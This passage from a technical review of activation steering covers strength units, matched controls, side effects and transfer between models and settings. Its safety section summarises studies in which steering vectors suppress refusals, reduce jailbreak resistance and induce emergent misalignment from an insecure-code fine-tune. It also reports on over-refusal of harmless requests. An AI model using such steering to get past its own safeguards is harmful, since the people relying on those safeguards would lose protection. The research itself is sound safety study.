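Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, but this evidence is less convincing. Steering along random directions, as a control, also had reversal rates of 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions. A neutral control should help about as often as it hurts, so the measure may count inputs on which the model already favoured the wrong answer. The comparison between cleaned and original vectors doesn't depend on this measure.

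A different estimator of spread could not have produced these gains, because a standard deviation or a MAD measures how widely activations vary along a vector, and that is almost independent of how strongly the model reacts to a push along it. The 15 directions with the largest variance were about as unrelated to the 15 with the largest curvature as two random sets of directions are to each other.

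### Minimising collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the opposite assumption, that a push does more harm along directions the activations use heavily. Their method, COAST, turns each activation h to a chosen cosine with the steering direction while keeping its length. Many activations x satisfy those two conditions, and COAST looks for the one with the smallest value of

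J = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. If activations used all directions equally, the answer would be a plain rotation of h towards the steering direction.

In Qwen2.5 14B, J had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support for the method than it seems, because most of the points came from varying the strength. J and the loss of accuracy both increase with strength, so an unweighted squared distance might have correlated just as well.

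Comparing COAST with plain rotation isolates the effect of Σ. The table averages results over all the strengths Nguyen and colleagues tried. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that steering made the model answer.

| Model | Attack success, rotation → COAST | Benchmark accuracy, rotation → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 → 52.1 | 66.0 → 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 → 54.8 | 60.1 → 60.4 |
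| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 → 6.9 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 → 19.5 | 71.9 → 72.2 |

The gains are small and mixed, as expected if variance and sensitivity are nearly unrelated. Outliers may also weaken COAST. Σ uses squared values, so if the reference text includes start tokens that haven't been rescaled, their direction could account for nearly all of Σ, and COAST would then mostly protect that one direction.

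COAST had up to 20 per cent higher accuracy than ordinary addition at the same attack success. Most of this advantage probably comes from rotation, since COAST barely improved on plain rotation. Aparin and Gaintseva found that rotation did worse than addition at high strengths, but they chose the added step separately for each token, unlike in ordinary addition.

### Norm-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls

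To find out whether an effect belongs to a particular vector, an experimenter needs to compare it with other vectors of similar force. Researchers use three main kinds of matched control:

- A norm-matched control is a random direction with the same step length.
- A label-shuffled control comes from the same contrastive pairs, but the experimenter swaps the positive and negative examples in a random half of them before averaging. The result is then rescaled to the real vector's length.
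- A KL-matched control is a random direction with its step adjusted until it moves the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as far as the real vector does.

Giving random control vectors the same length as the steering vector is a weak match because random directions often have little effect on the output. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a random step would have had to be nearly four times as long as the real one to disturb the output as much. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) points out that equal length does not guarantee equal disruption. A real vector can beat norm-matched controls merely because the controls hardly affected the model.

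In each of 109 settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 norm-matched, 20 KL-matched and 20 label-shuffled control vectors. The real vectors changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the average for each kind of control was close to zero. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched controls in 96 per cent of settings, of the KL-matched controls in 84 per cent and of the label-shuffled controls in 72 per cent.

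These controls tested only the intended effect. La Cava and Tagarelli found that random vectors of equal length lowered benchmark scores as much as real steering vectors did. A vector's intended effect can therefore depend on its direction even when the damage to general ability does not. KL-matched controls are of limited use for studying this damage because they fix the amount of disruption in advance.

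### SteerCheck and the limits of matched controls

To examine how controls behave, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy and compared the steering vector with 960 control vectors. All were scaled to produce a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 on neutral prompts. A third of the controls were random directions, a third were computed from shuffled labels, and a third lay in the space spanned by the eight directions in which activations vary most.

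The random directions were unrelated to sycophancy, but on average they achieved 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect. If they only added noise, the average would be near zero. Any disruption probably weakens the model's initial preference for the sycophantic answer, which is scored as an improvement.

Many label-shuffled vectors still resembled the real vector, which was a different problem. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it.

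This happens because the pairs share a common direction. Shuffling the signs of n pairs shrinks that shared part by a factor of about √n, but it shrinks everything else just as much. Rescaling to full length then restores both. The typical size of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of their average, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A was 0.61 here, against a measured value of 0.58. Collecting more pairs does not reduce it. This may also explain why Raj's real vectors stood out least from their label-shuffled controls.

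Across all 960 controls, the effect rose quickly with similarity to the real vector and then levelled off:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.12 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

For one behaviour at one layer, a vector more than 70 degrees from the real steering vector had nearly three-quarters of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that a vector is better than an unrelated one, but not that it has isolated the concept.

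The vector seems to have made the models contradict people in general. This may be the most important side effect in the study, and none of the controls above would reveal it. Luo and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user was wrong about a fact and mirror-image prompts in which the user was right, then tested two models with two measures each. Steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four cases, but in three of them it also made the model less likely to agree with a user who was right.

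Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, report another random direction that changed the measured behaviour. They steered the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 to write stories with more or fewer social events, such as changes in a relationship. They set the step in standard deviations of the projection, measured at the end of the first event in each training story. At 16 standard deviations, steering one way raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. At 32 standard deviations, the changes were 26 and 33 points.

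Steering along a random direction with the same step length also lowered the share at both strengths. Part of the decrease under negative steering may therefore come from general disruption, although the real vector's effect still differed from the random one's under both positive and negative steering. Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effect varies between random directions.

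Averaging a control over both steering directions can hide this kind of disruption. If random pushes always lower a score by 5 points, they count as −5 when the goal is to raise the score and +5 when the goal is to lower it, so the average is zero. Raj's overall control averages combine both goals. In Raj's tests of free-form text, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, which may be an example of such an effect.

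### Safety

General benchmarks can miss a serious loss of safety. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models to reduce over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. To protect safety, they included examples of correct refusals when building the vectors. They then measured safety on plainly harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safeguards) before them.

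The table gives their results for an ordinary difference of means, in per cent before and after steering.

| Model | Borderline harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
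| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety on plain harmful requests mostly held up, but resistance to jailbreaks fell in every model. None of the changes in MMLU accuracy in this table was statistically significant. Finding no significant change is a weaker standard than Raj's, which requires evidence that the loss is small. Llama 3.1 8B's 7-point drop in MMLU accuracy would have exceeded even the 5-point budget.

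Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks move a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer jailbroken ones. If so, this off-target effect comes from the vector's direction. They chose the strength α from five values between 0.5 and 4, based on the trade-off between answering borderline requests and answering harmful ones. They report results only at the chosen strength, so a lower α might have preserved more resistance to jailbreaks. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to weaken this resistance most, which is consistent with an effect of strength.

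Strength has a more complicated effect in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and steered the original model by adding the average difference to its activations. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, and most of those categories were unrelated to code.

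Harmful answers became more common as strength increased, then less common at higher strengths as the text degenerated. The measure partly explains the drop, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is both harmful and reasonably coherent. Someone who tested only a very high strength could therefore conclude that the vector was fairly safe, even though it would have been more dangerous at a lower strength.

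Cao and colleagues also found that steering often caused more misalignment than the training used to derive the vector. But their main experiments used α = 3, which is three times the average change in activations caused by the training. The comparison would be fairer at α = 1, or at several strengths for both methods.

Removing sharp directions from a steering vector doesn't make steering safe, because less disruption also makes a harmful vector more effective. When Azizi and colleagues reversed their refusal vectors to make Qwen2.5 7B answer harmful requests, the model failed to refuse 80 per cent of them with the cleaned vector and 68 per cent with the original.

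### Too little strength

If the steering strength is too low, an experimenter may wrongly conclude that a vector has no effect, or even that it points the wrong way. With Yap's autonomy vector at α = 1, the model asked the user for help 1.46 times per task instead of 1.04, an increase that was not statistically significant. At α = 2, it asked only 0.12 times.

Which tokens are steered also matters. The same vector at α = 2 had no detectable effect when Yap added it only to the tokens the model generated, not to the prompt.

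Jung and colleagues tested strengths from 1 to 32 standard deviations and report the intended changes at 16 and 32. Someone who treated three standard deviations as a safety limit would probably have missed these changes, and someone who stopped testing at 8 might have too.

Small steps also make side effects harder to detect. Ong and colleagues could detect changes no smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points. If effects are proportional to strength, using a fifth of the range would reduce the median significant side effect to 0.04 or 0.05 points. Most side effects would then go undetected, and the steering would look more selective than it is.

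A negative result is more informative if the experimenter also reports how far the step moved the output. As a further check, Luo and colleagues recommend testing directions with a known similarity to an effective vector, to find how similar a direction must be before the experiment detects it.

### Whether the wrong unit caused the damage

Each of these studies varied the strength, the direction or both, but kept to one way of converting α into a step.

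| Study | How it set the step | What the comparisons test |
|---|---|---|
| Raj | Common vector length in each layer | Strength; direction |
| Bas and Novak | Multiples of the mean difference | Strength |
| Ong and colleagues | A scale for each layer, within a range free of degenerate text | Strength; direction |
| Yap | Multiples of a classifier-based vector | Strength; direction |
| Azizi and colleagues | Multiples of the mean difference | Direction |
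| Nguyen and colleagues | Target cosine | Strength; direction |
| Luo and colleagues | KL divergence | Direction |
| Jung and colleagues | Standard deviation of the projection | Strength; direction |
| Goyal and Daumé | Multiples of a learned vector, tuned | Side effects at one tuned strength |
| Cao and colleagues | Multiples of the change due to training | Strength |

An inflated unit cannot explain several of the results. Raj, and separately Goyal and Daumé, chose α by testing the steered model, so if the unit had been too large by a constant factor, they would have chosen a smaller α. The damage that remained after tuning must have another cause, unless even their smallest strength was too large. That could be the case under Raj's 1-point budget, where 32 of the 56 cases had no acceptable strength of 0.5 or more. Ong and colleagues likewise found side effects at strengths they had already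 limited by looking at the text.

The unit of strength is more plausibly at fault when the same multiple works in one case and fails in another. In a pilot of 30 stories per setting, Jung and colleagues applied the same multiples of the standard deviation to Gemma 4 31B. At the higher strengths, both directions reduced social events and much of the text degenerated. A heavy-tailed projection could have inflated Gemma's standard deviation. The measurements came from the ends of events, so start tokens were not the cause, but other outliers could have been. The choice of layer or direction could explain the failure equally well.

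The contrast between Yap's deference and tool-use vectors, at layers 15 and 21, is another possible example. The reported multiples imply a root mean square activation of 8.4 at layer 15 and 5.6 at layer 21. But Yap set the sparse autoencoders' learning rates in inverse proportion to activation size, and the rate at layer 15 was twice the rate at layer 21, which implies that activations were smaller at layer 15. A few tokens with very large activations may have inflated the 8.4. If so, the deference step that caused the breakdown was larger, relative to the activations of ordinary tokens, than its multiple of 10.2 suggests.

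The indirect case that a bad unit can cause damage is still strong. Start tokens can inflate a standard deviation more than tenfold, the step grows by the same factor if α stays fixed, and longer steps do more damage. But there is no evidence of how often this has happened in practice. An experimenter could test for it by computing the standard deviation and the MAD from the same calibration set, steering along one vector by α times each, and comparing the intended effects and side effects. If the longer step adds side effects without improving the intended behaviour, the choice of unit caused them.

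## Whether any unit carries over between layers, models and settings

A good unit would let a strength chosen for one layer, model or setting work in another. Scaling strength by activation length removes much of the difference between layers and between models, but the best strengths still differ by a factor of two or more, sometimes far more.

### Between layers

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, carried a range of strengths from one layer to another. They built refusal vectors from seven safety data sets and rescaled each vector to length 1. They had set their doses at block 13 but steered at block 16, where activations are longer, so they converted each dose:

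step at block 16 = dose · (median length at block 16 / median length at block 13)

The ratio was 1.36 in Tülu 3 8B and 1.14 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so a dose of 5 became a step of 6.8 in Tülu and 5.7 in Llama. Both models come from the same base model, so even closely related models need separate ratios. The final experiments used only block 16, so the rescaling only set a range to search. Nobody checked whether a converted dose has the same effect at both blocks.

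Rescaling the vectors to length 1 also changed which ones looked efficient. The raw vectors for Tülu had lengths from 2.8 to 5.9, so a step of 6.8 is 2.5 times the shortest vector but 1.1 times the longest. The longest would look twice as efficient if strength were reported in multiples of the raw vector, even though both moved the activation the same distance.

Bodin and colleagues recorded the smallest dose that changed the model's answer to each prompt. The table gives the median doses, converted to step lengths, for the vector built from all the data sets combined.

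| Benchmark | Steered towards | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | Compliance | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | Compliance | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| XSTest (harmless but alarming) | Refusal | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| OR-Bench (harmless but alarming) | Refusal | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests) | Refusal | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The step sizes carry over fairly well between these two related models but badly between prompts. In Tülu, with the same vector at the same layer, making the model refuse an ordinary request took a step five times as large as making it refuse an OR-Bench request. One scale per layer cannot remove that difference, because the model is probably much closer to refusing the OR-Bench requests before any steering.

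### Between models

Less closely related models can need very different raw strengths. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed the tense and aspect of verbs, for example from "she drives" to "she was driving". They added a vector of length 1, multiplied by a strength α, at the last position before each new token, and tried a range of strengths at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B needed an α between 5 and 25, while Qwen2.5 7B needed 100 to 250.

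The best α also rose with depth in both models. Activations are longer in deeper layers and generally longer in Qwen, which explains both patterns at least roughly. Klerings and colleagues also found that the component of the activation that encodes the original tense grows with depth, staying about the same size relative to the whole activation. A step that has to outweigh this component must therefore grow too.

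They call activation length a useful heuristic but still recommend tuning. Dividing the steering strength by activation length could bring the two models' ranges together, but it would not narrow the fivefold range within Llama. In a small set of examples, the effect also depended on which token was steered. The same vector could change the tense of a sentence, do nothing or produce broken text, and it worked best when applied just before the model generated the verb.

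In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) expressed steering strength, α, as a multiple of the average activation length on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They trained three models on facts the models had not known, which made the models worse at recalling facts they had known. They then tried to recover the lost facts by steering along single sparse-autoencoder features at the middle layer, searching α from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

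For comparison, they measured the displacement that steering was supposed to reverse, which is the distance between the average activations of a model trained only on unknown facts and those of one trained only on known facts. In all 12 cases, the best step was 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as this displacement. The average lengths below follow from the published steps and strengths.

| Model | Average length on Alpaca | Displacement | Displacement / length | Best α | Step / displacement |
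|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 | 2.03 | 18% | 0.35–0.70 | 1.9–3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 227 | 45.3 | 20% | 0.45–0.75 | 2.3–3.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 8.0 | 1.49 | 19% | 0.55–0.75 | 3.0–4.1 |

Dimakopoulos and colleagues attribute the overshoot to measuring the unit on Alpaca instead of on their own questions. This explanation is doubtful, because they chose α by its effect on accuracy. If the unit had been twice as large as it should have been, they would have chosen an α half as large. Their grid included an α of about 0.2, which would have matched the displacement.

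The screening procedure is a more likely cause. Before tuning anything, the researchers tested every feature at α = 0.4, about twice the displacement, and kept the 40 that did best. Features that work only with small steps would have been dropped. The researchers also suggest that later layers correct for imprecise steering, so an overshoot does little harm.

The same figures are good evidence for using activation length as a unit. Average lengths differ by a factor of 28 between Mistral and Gemma, yet the displacement is 18 to 20 per cent of the length in every model, and the best strengths all lie between 0.35 and 0.75. That agreement is partly an artefact, because three of the 12 strengths were the highest values tested and the best values might be higher. The strengths also worked nearly as well on new questions of the same kind, where the average relative gain in accuracy was 21.2 per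 cent, compared with 23.0 per cent on the questions used for tuning.

Robust units have a weaker record so far, as PRISM's selected strengths differed eightfold between models when measured in MADs.

### From chat to agents

A strength can also fail to carry over within one model when the setting changes. Researchers usually tune steering on single questions in a chat, but developers may use the model as an agent that uses tools over many steps. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured how the effect of steering changes between the two.

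The obvious measure is a ratio of effects at one strength:

T = effect as an agent / effect in chat

A low T can mean that the model needs stronger steering to reach the same result, or that it can't reach that result at any strength. Suppose the effect in chat follows the curve α² / (α² + 10²), which reaches half its maximum at α = 10. One agent's curve has the same shape but half the maximum. A second agent's curve has the same maximum as in chat, but reaches half of it at α = 17.3.

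| α | Chat | Agent with a lower ceiling | T | Agent with a shifted curve | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 57% | 0.71 |
| 40 | 94% | 47% | 0.50 | 84% | 0.89 |

The two agents look identical at α = 10. Multiplying α by 1.73 fully corrects the second, but no change of strength or unit can correct the first.

Pinto therefore tested a range of strengths in both settings and compared the midpoints, the strengths at which the fitted curves reach half their effect. In "bypass" runs the vector suppressed refusals, and in "induce" runs it brought out the target behaviour.

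| Model and run | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| OLMo 2 7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

In four of the six runs, the agent needed a clearly lower steering strength than the chat model. For Qwen2.5 7B in the bypass run, the chat strength was almost three times the equivalent strength for the agent. Llama was the only model that needed a higher strength as an agent, but that result is fragile because the confidence interval for the change included zero when Pinto left out the highest strengths, where readings are less reliable.

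The ratio T would not have shown any of this. In each of the five runs for which Pinto calculated it, T was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama, and from 10.05 down to 0.84 for the induce run of Qwen2.5 7B. At high strengths T was close to 1 for both models, although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

The ceilings of the fitted curves agreed to within 0.013 between the two settings, and a sideways change fitted better than a vertical one in all five runs. Both results suggest that the curve mostly shifts sideways. However, equal ceilings do not prove that the achievable effect is equal, because a bypass run reaches its ceiling when no refusals are left, however many there were to remove.

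Activation length does not account for the shift. Activations were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in the agent setting in all five runs that Pinto checked, so a proportional rule predicts that each midpoint falls in proportion. Llama's midpoint instead rose by 21 per cent, and the midpoint of Qwen's bypass run fell by 64 per cent. Pinto also found that activations start at a different point along the steering direction in the agent setting, but correcting for this still predicted a fall for Llama.

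Activation length worked better for comparing models. The raw chat midpoints differ by a factor of 479 between models, and dividing each by its model's activation length reduces this to 21.7. Pinto describes this as removing about 96 per cent of the spread, but it removes half on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios better.

Most of the remaining spread comes from one model, Gemma 3 12B. Without it, the normalised midpoints differ by a factor of only 2.7, well inside the limit of 10 that Pinto had set in advance. Gemma's midpoint must therefore differ from all the others by a factor of at least eight. An experimenter who had tested only the other five runs would have had good reason to trust the unit, but would then have been wrong by a factor of eight or more on Gemma.

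Before steering Gemma, Pinto predicted from measurements of the other models that Gemma's midpoint would rise in the agent setting, but it fell by 38 per cent. Pinto advises sweeping the strength in the setting where the model will be used.

Such a sweep needs a check on text quality. In an induce run with OLMo 2 7B, the agent's effect was almost complete at α = 30 but had vanished by α = 43, where only 1 per cent of the output was coherent. This collapse made the fitted midpoint rise by about 20, even though the point where the measured effect first crossed one half had fallen by 3.6. Pinto therefore excluded the run.

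### Narrowing the search with cheap geometry

If a sweep is unavoidable, measurements of the activations may still make it shorter. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used the discriminability index, d′, to decide which layers to try. They projected the training examples onto the steering vector and calculated

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √( (s₊² + s₋²) / 2 )

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. A d′ of 5 means that the two averages are five standard deviations apart. The calculation uses activations that the experimenter already has from building the vector.

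Hundia and colleagues compared a full search over 22 layers and five strengths (110 steered runs per behaviour) with a search over only the three layers with the highest d′ (15 runs). They tested five behaviours in three models and measured how much of the best layer's improvement the shorter search recovered.

| Test and source of the vector | Median recovered, top layer only | Median recovered, top three layers |
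|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

This is a large saving, typically with almost no loss, but there were some failures that the medians don't show. With vectors from the last response token, the three chosen layers raised Qwen3.5 9B's hallucination score only from 0.13 to 0.19, whereas the best layer raised it to 0.48. The test sets were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts.

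The method narrows the search for a layer but not for a strength. Each selected layer still required trying all five strengths, from 1 to 10 times the mean difference. Doubling every activation would leave d′ unchanged, so d′ gives no information about step length.

At most one of two units, the contrast and the standard deviation, can carry over between the behaviours tested. One contrast is the distance between the averages, which equals d′ standard deviations. In multiple choice, the highest d′ was roughly 5 to 10 for three of the behaviours and 1.7 to 2.5 for survival instinct and sycophancy. A strength held fixed in one unit therefore varies up to sixfold in the other.

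Hundia and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues, who train a classifier to shorten the search for a steering strength. Pinto points out that the classifier needs examples already labelled by whether steering succeeded, so someone has to first generate and score steered outputs.

### Training the strength with the direction

Another proposal, from Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, is to train the strength α together with the steering vector v, which removes the separate choice of strength. It applies to vectors found by gradient descent instead of a difference of means, where the experimenter adjusts v until adding it makes the model produce text about a target concept. Experimenters usually choose α after this training, which can take hundreds of steered responses for every vector.

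The difficulty is that only the product αv affects the model. If α is large, a small change in v moves the activation a long way, and training can become unstable. If one of the two learns much faster than the other, the slower one contributes almost nothing. Bao and colleagues worked out how the settings should change with the number of coordinates, d, so that neither problem gets worse in wider models:

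- The learning rate for v should be proportional to 1/√d, and the learning rate for α to √d.
- Each coordinate of v should start at a size of about 1/√d, and α should start at β√d, where β is a constant.

Going from 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates, for example, doubles the starting α and its learning rate, and halves the learning rate for v.

Under these rules, the first step, αv, grows in proportion to √d, because the starting v has roughly the same length in every model. The theory assumes that a typical coordinate of an activation has the same size at every width. If so, activation length also grows as √d, and the first step is a constant fraction of it.

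That assumption does not hold for real models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have similar widths, 4,096 and 3,584, but needed very different strengths in the tense experiments. Bao and colleagues therefore still tune the learning rates and starting sizes by grid search, once for each layer of each model, and then reuse them for every concept. The search is worth the effort for someone who needs hundreds of vectors at one layer, but much less so for someone who needs only one.

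With joint training, vectors applied to only a few prompt tokens did better than vectors applied to the whole sequence on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts. Bao and colleagues also report a better balance between general ability and resistance to attacks that try to suppress the concept. But the trained strength is specific to one vector at one layer, so it doesn't help in choosing a strength for another model.

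### What a good unit saves

A unit of strength can set a sensible range to search. In MoRFI, strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 covered three models whose activation lengths differ 28-fold. A grid that doubles at each step needs five values to cover that range. Covering the same steps in raw units, from about 0.4 in Mistral to 170 in Gemma, would take ten values, so the unit makes the search modestly but usefully shorter.

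A common scale can also make reports comparable. An α of 200 in Qwen and an α of 10 in Llama may be similar fractions of the activation, but without a common scale the first looks excessive.

No unit has yet removed the need to sweep over strengths. Even after rescaling, the best strength varies with the prompt, the setting and the direction of the vector. Two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how strongly they can be applied before the model's output degrades. Outliers affect only the scale, so a robust estimator can prevent a bad starting range but can't make a tuned strength carry over to another layer, model or setting.

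### What to report

Another researcher can reproduce a step, and convert it into any other unit, if a paper gives six things:

- **Step length.** Give the distance moved in the model's own activation units, along with α and the length of the vector. If the step varies between tokens, give its median and range.
- **Estimator.** For activation length, say whether the figure is a mean, a median or a root mean square. For a MAD, say whether it includes the factor of 1.4826.
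- **Layer.** State the numbering and whether the edit comes before or after the block. The input of block 16 and the output of block 15 are the same place when numbering starts at zero.
- **Token positions.** List the positions used to build the vector, to measure the scale and to steer, because these are often three different sets.
- **Calibration set.** Name the texts and their number and length, and say whether the start token and chat template were included.
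- **Numerical precision.** State the precision of the weights, which may have affected activation lengths in Shi's experiment.
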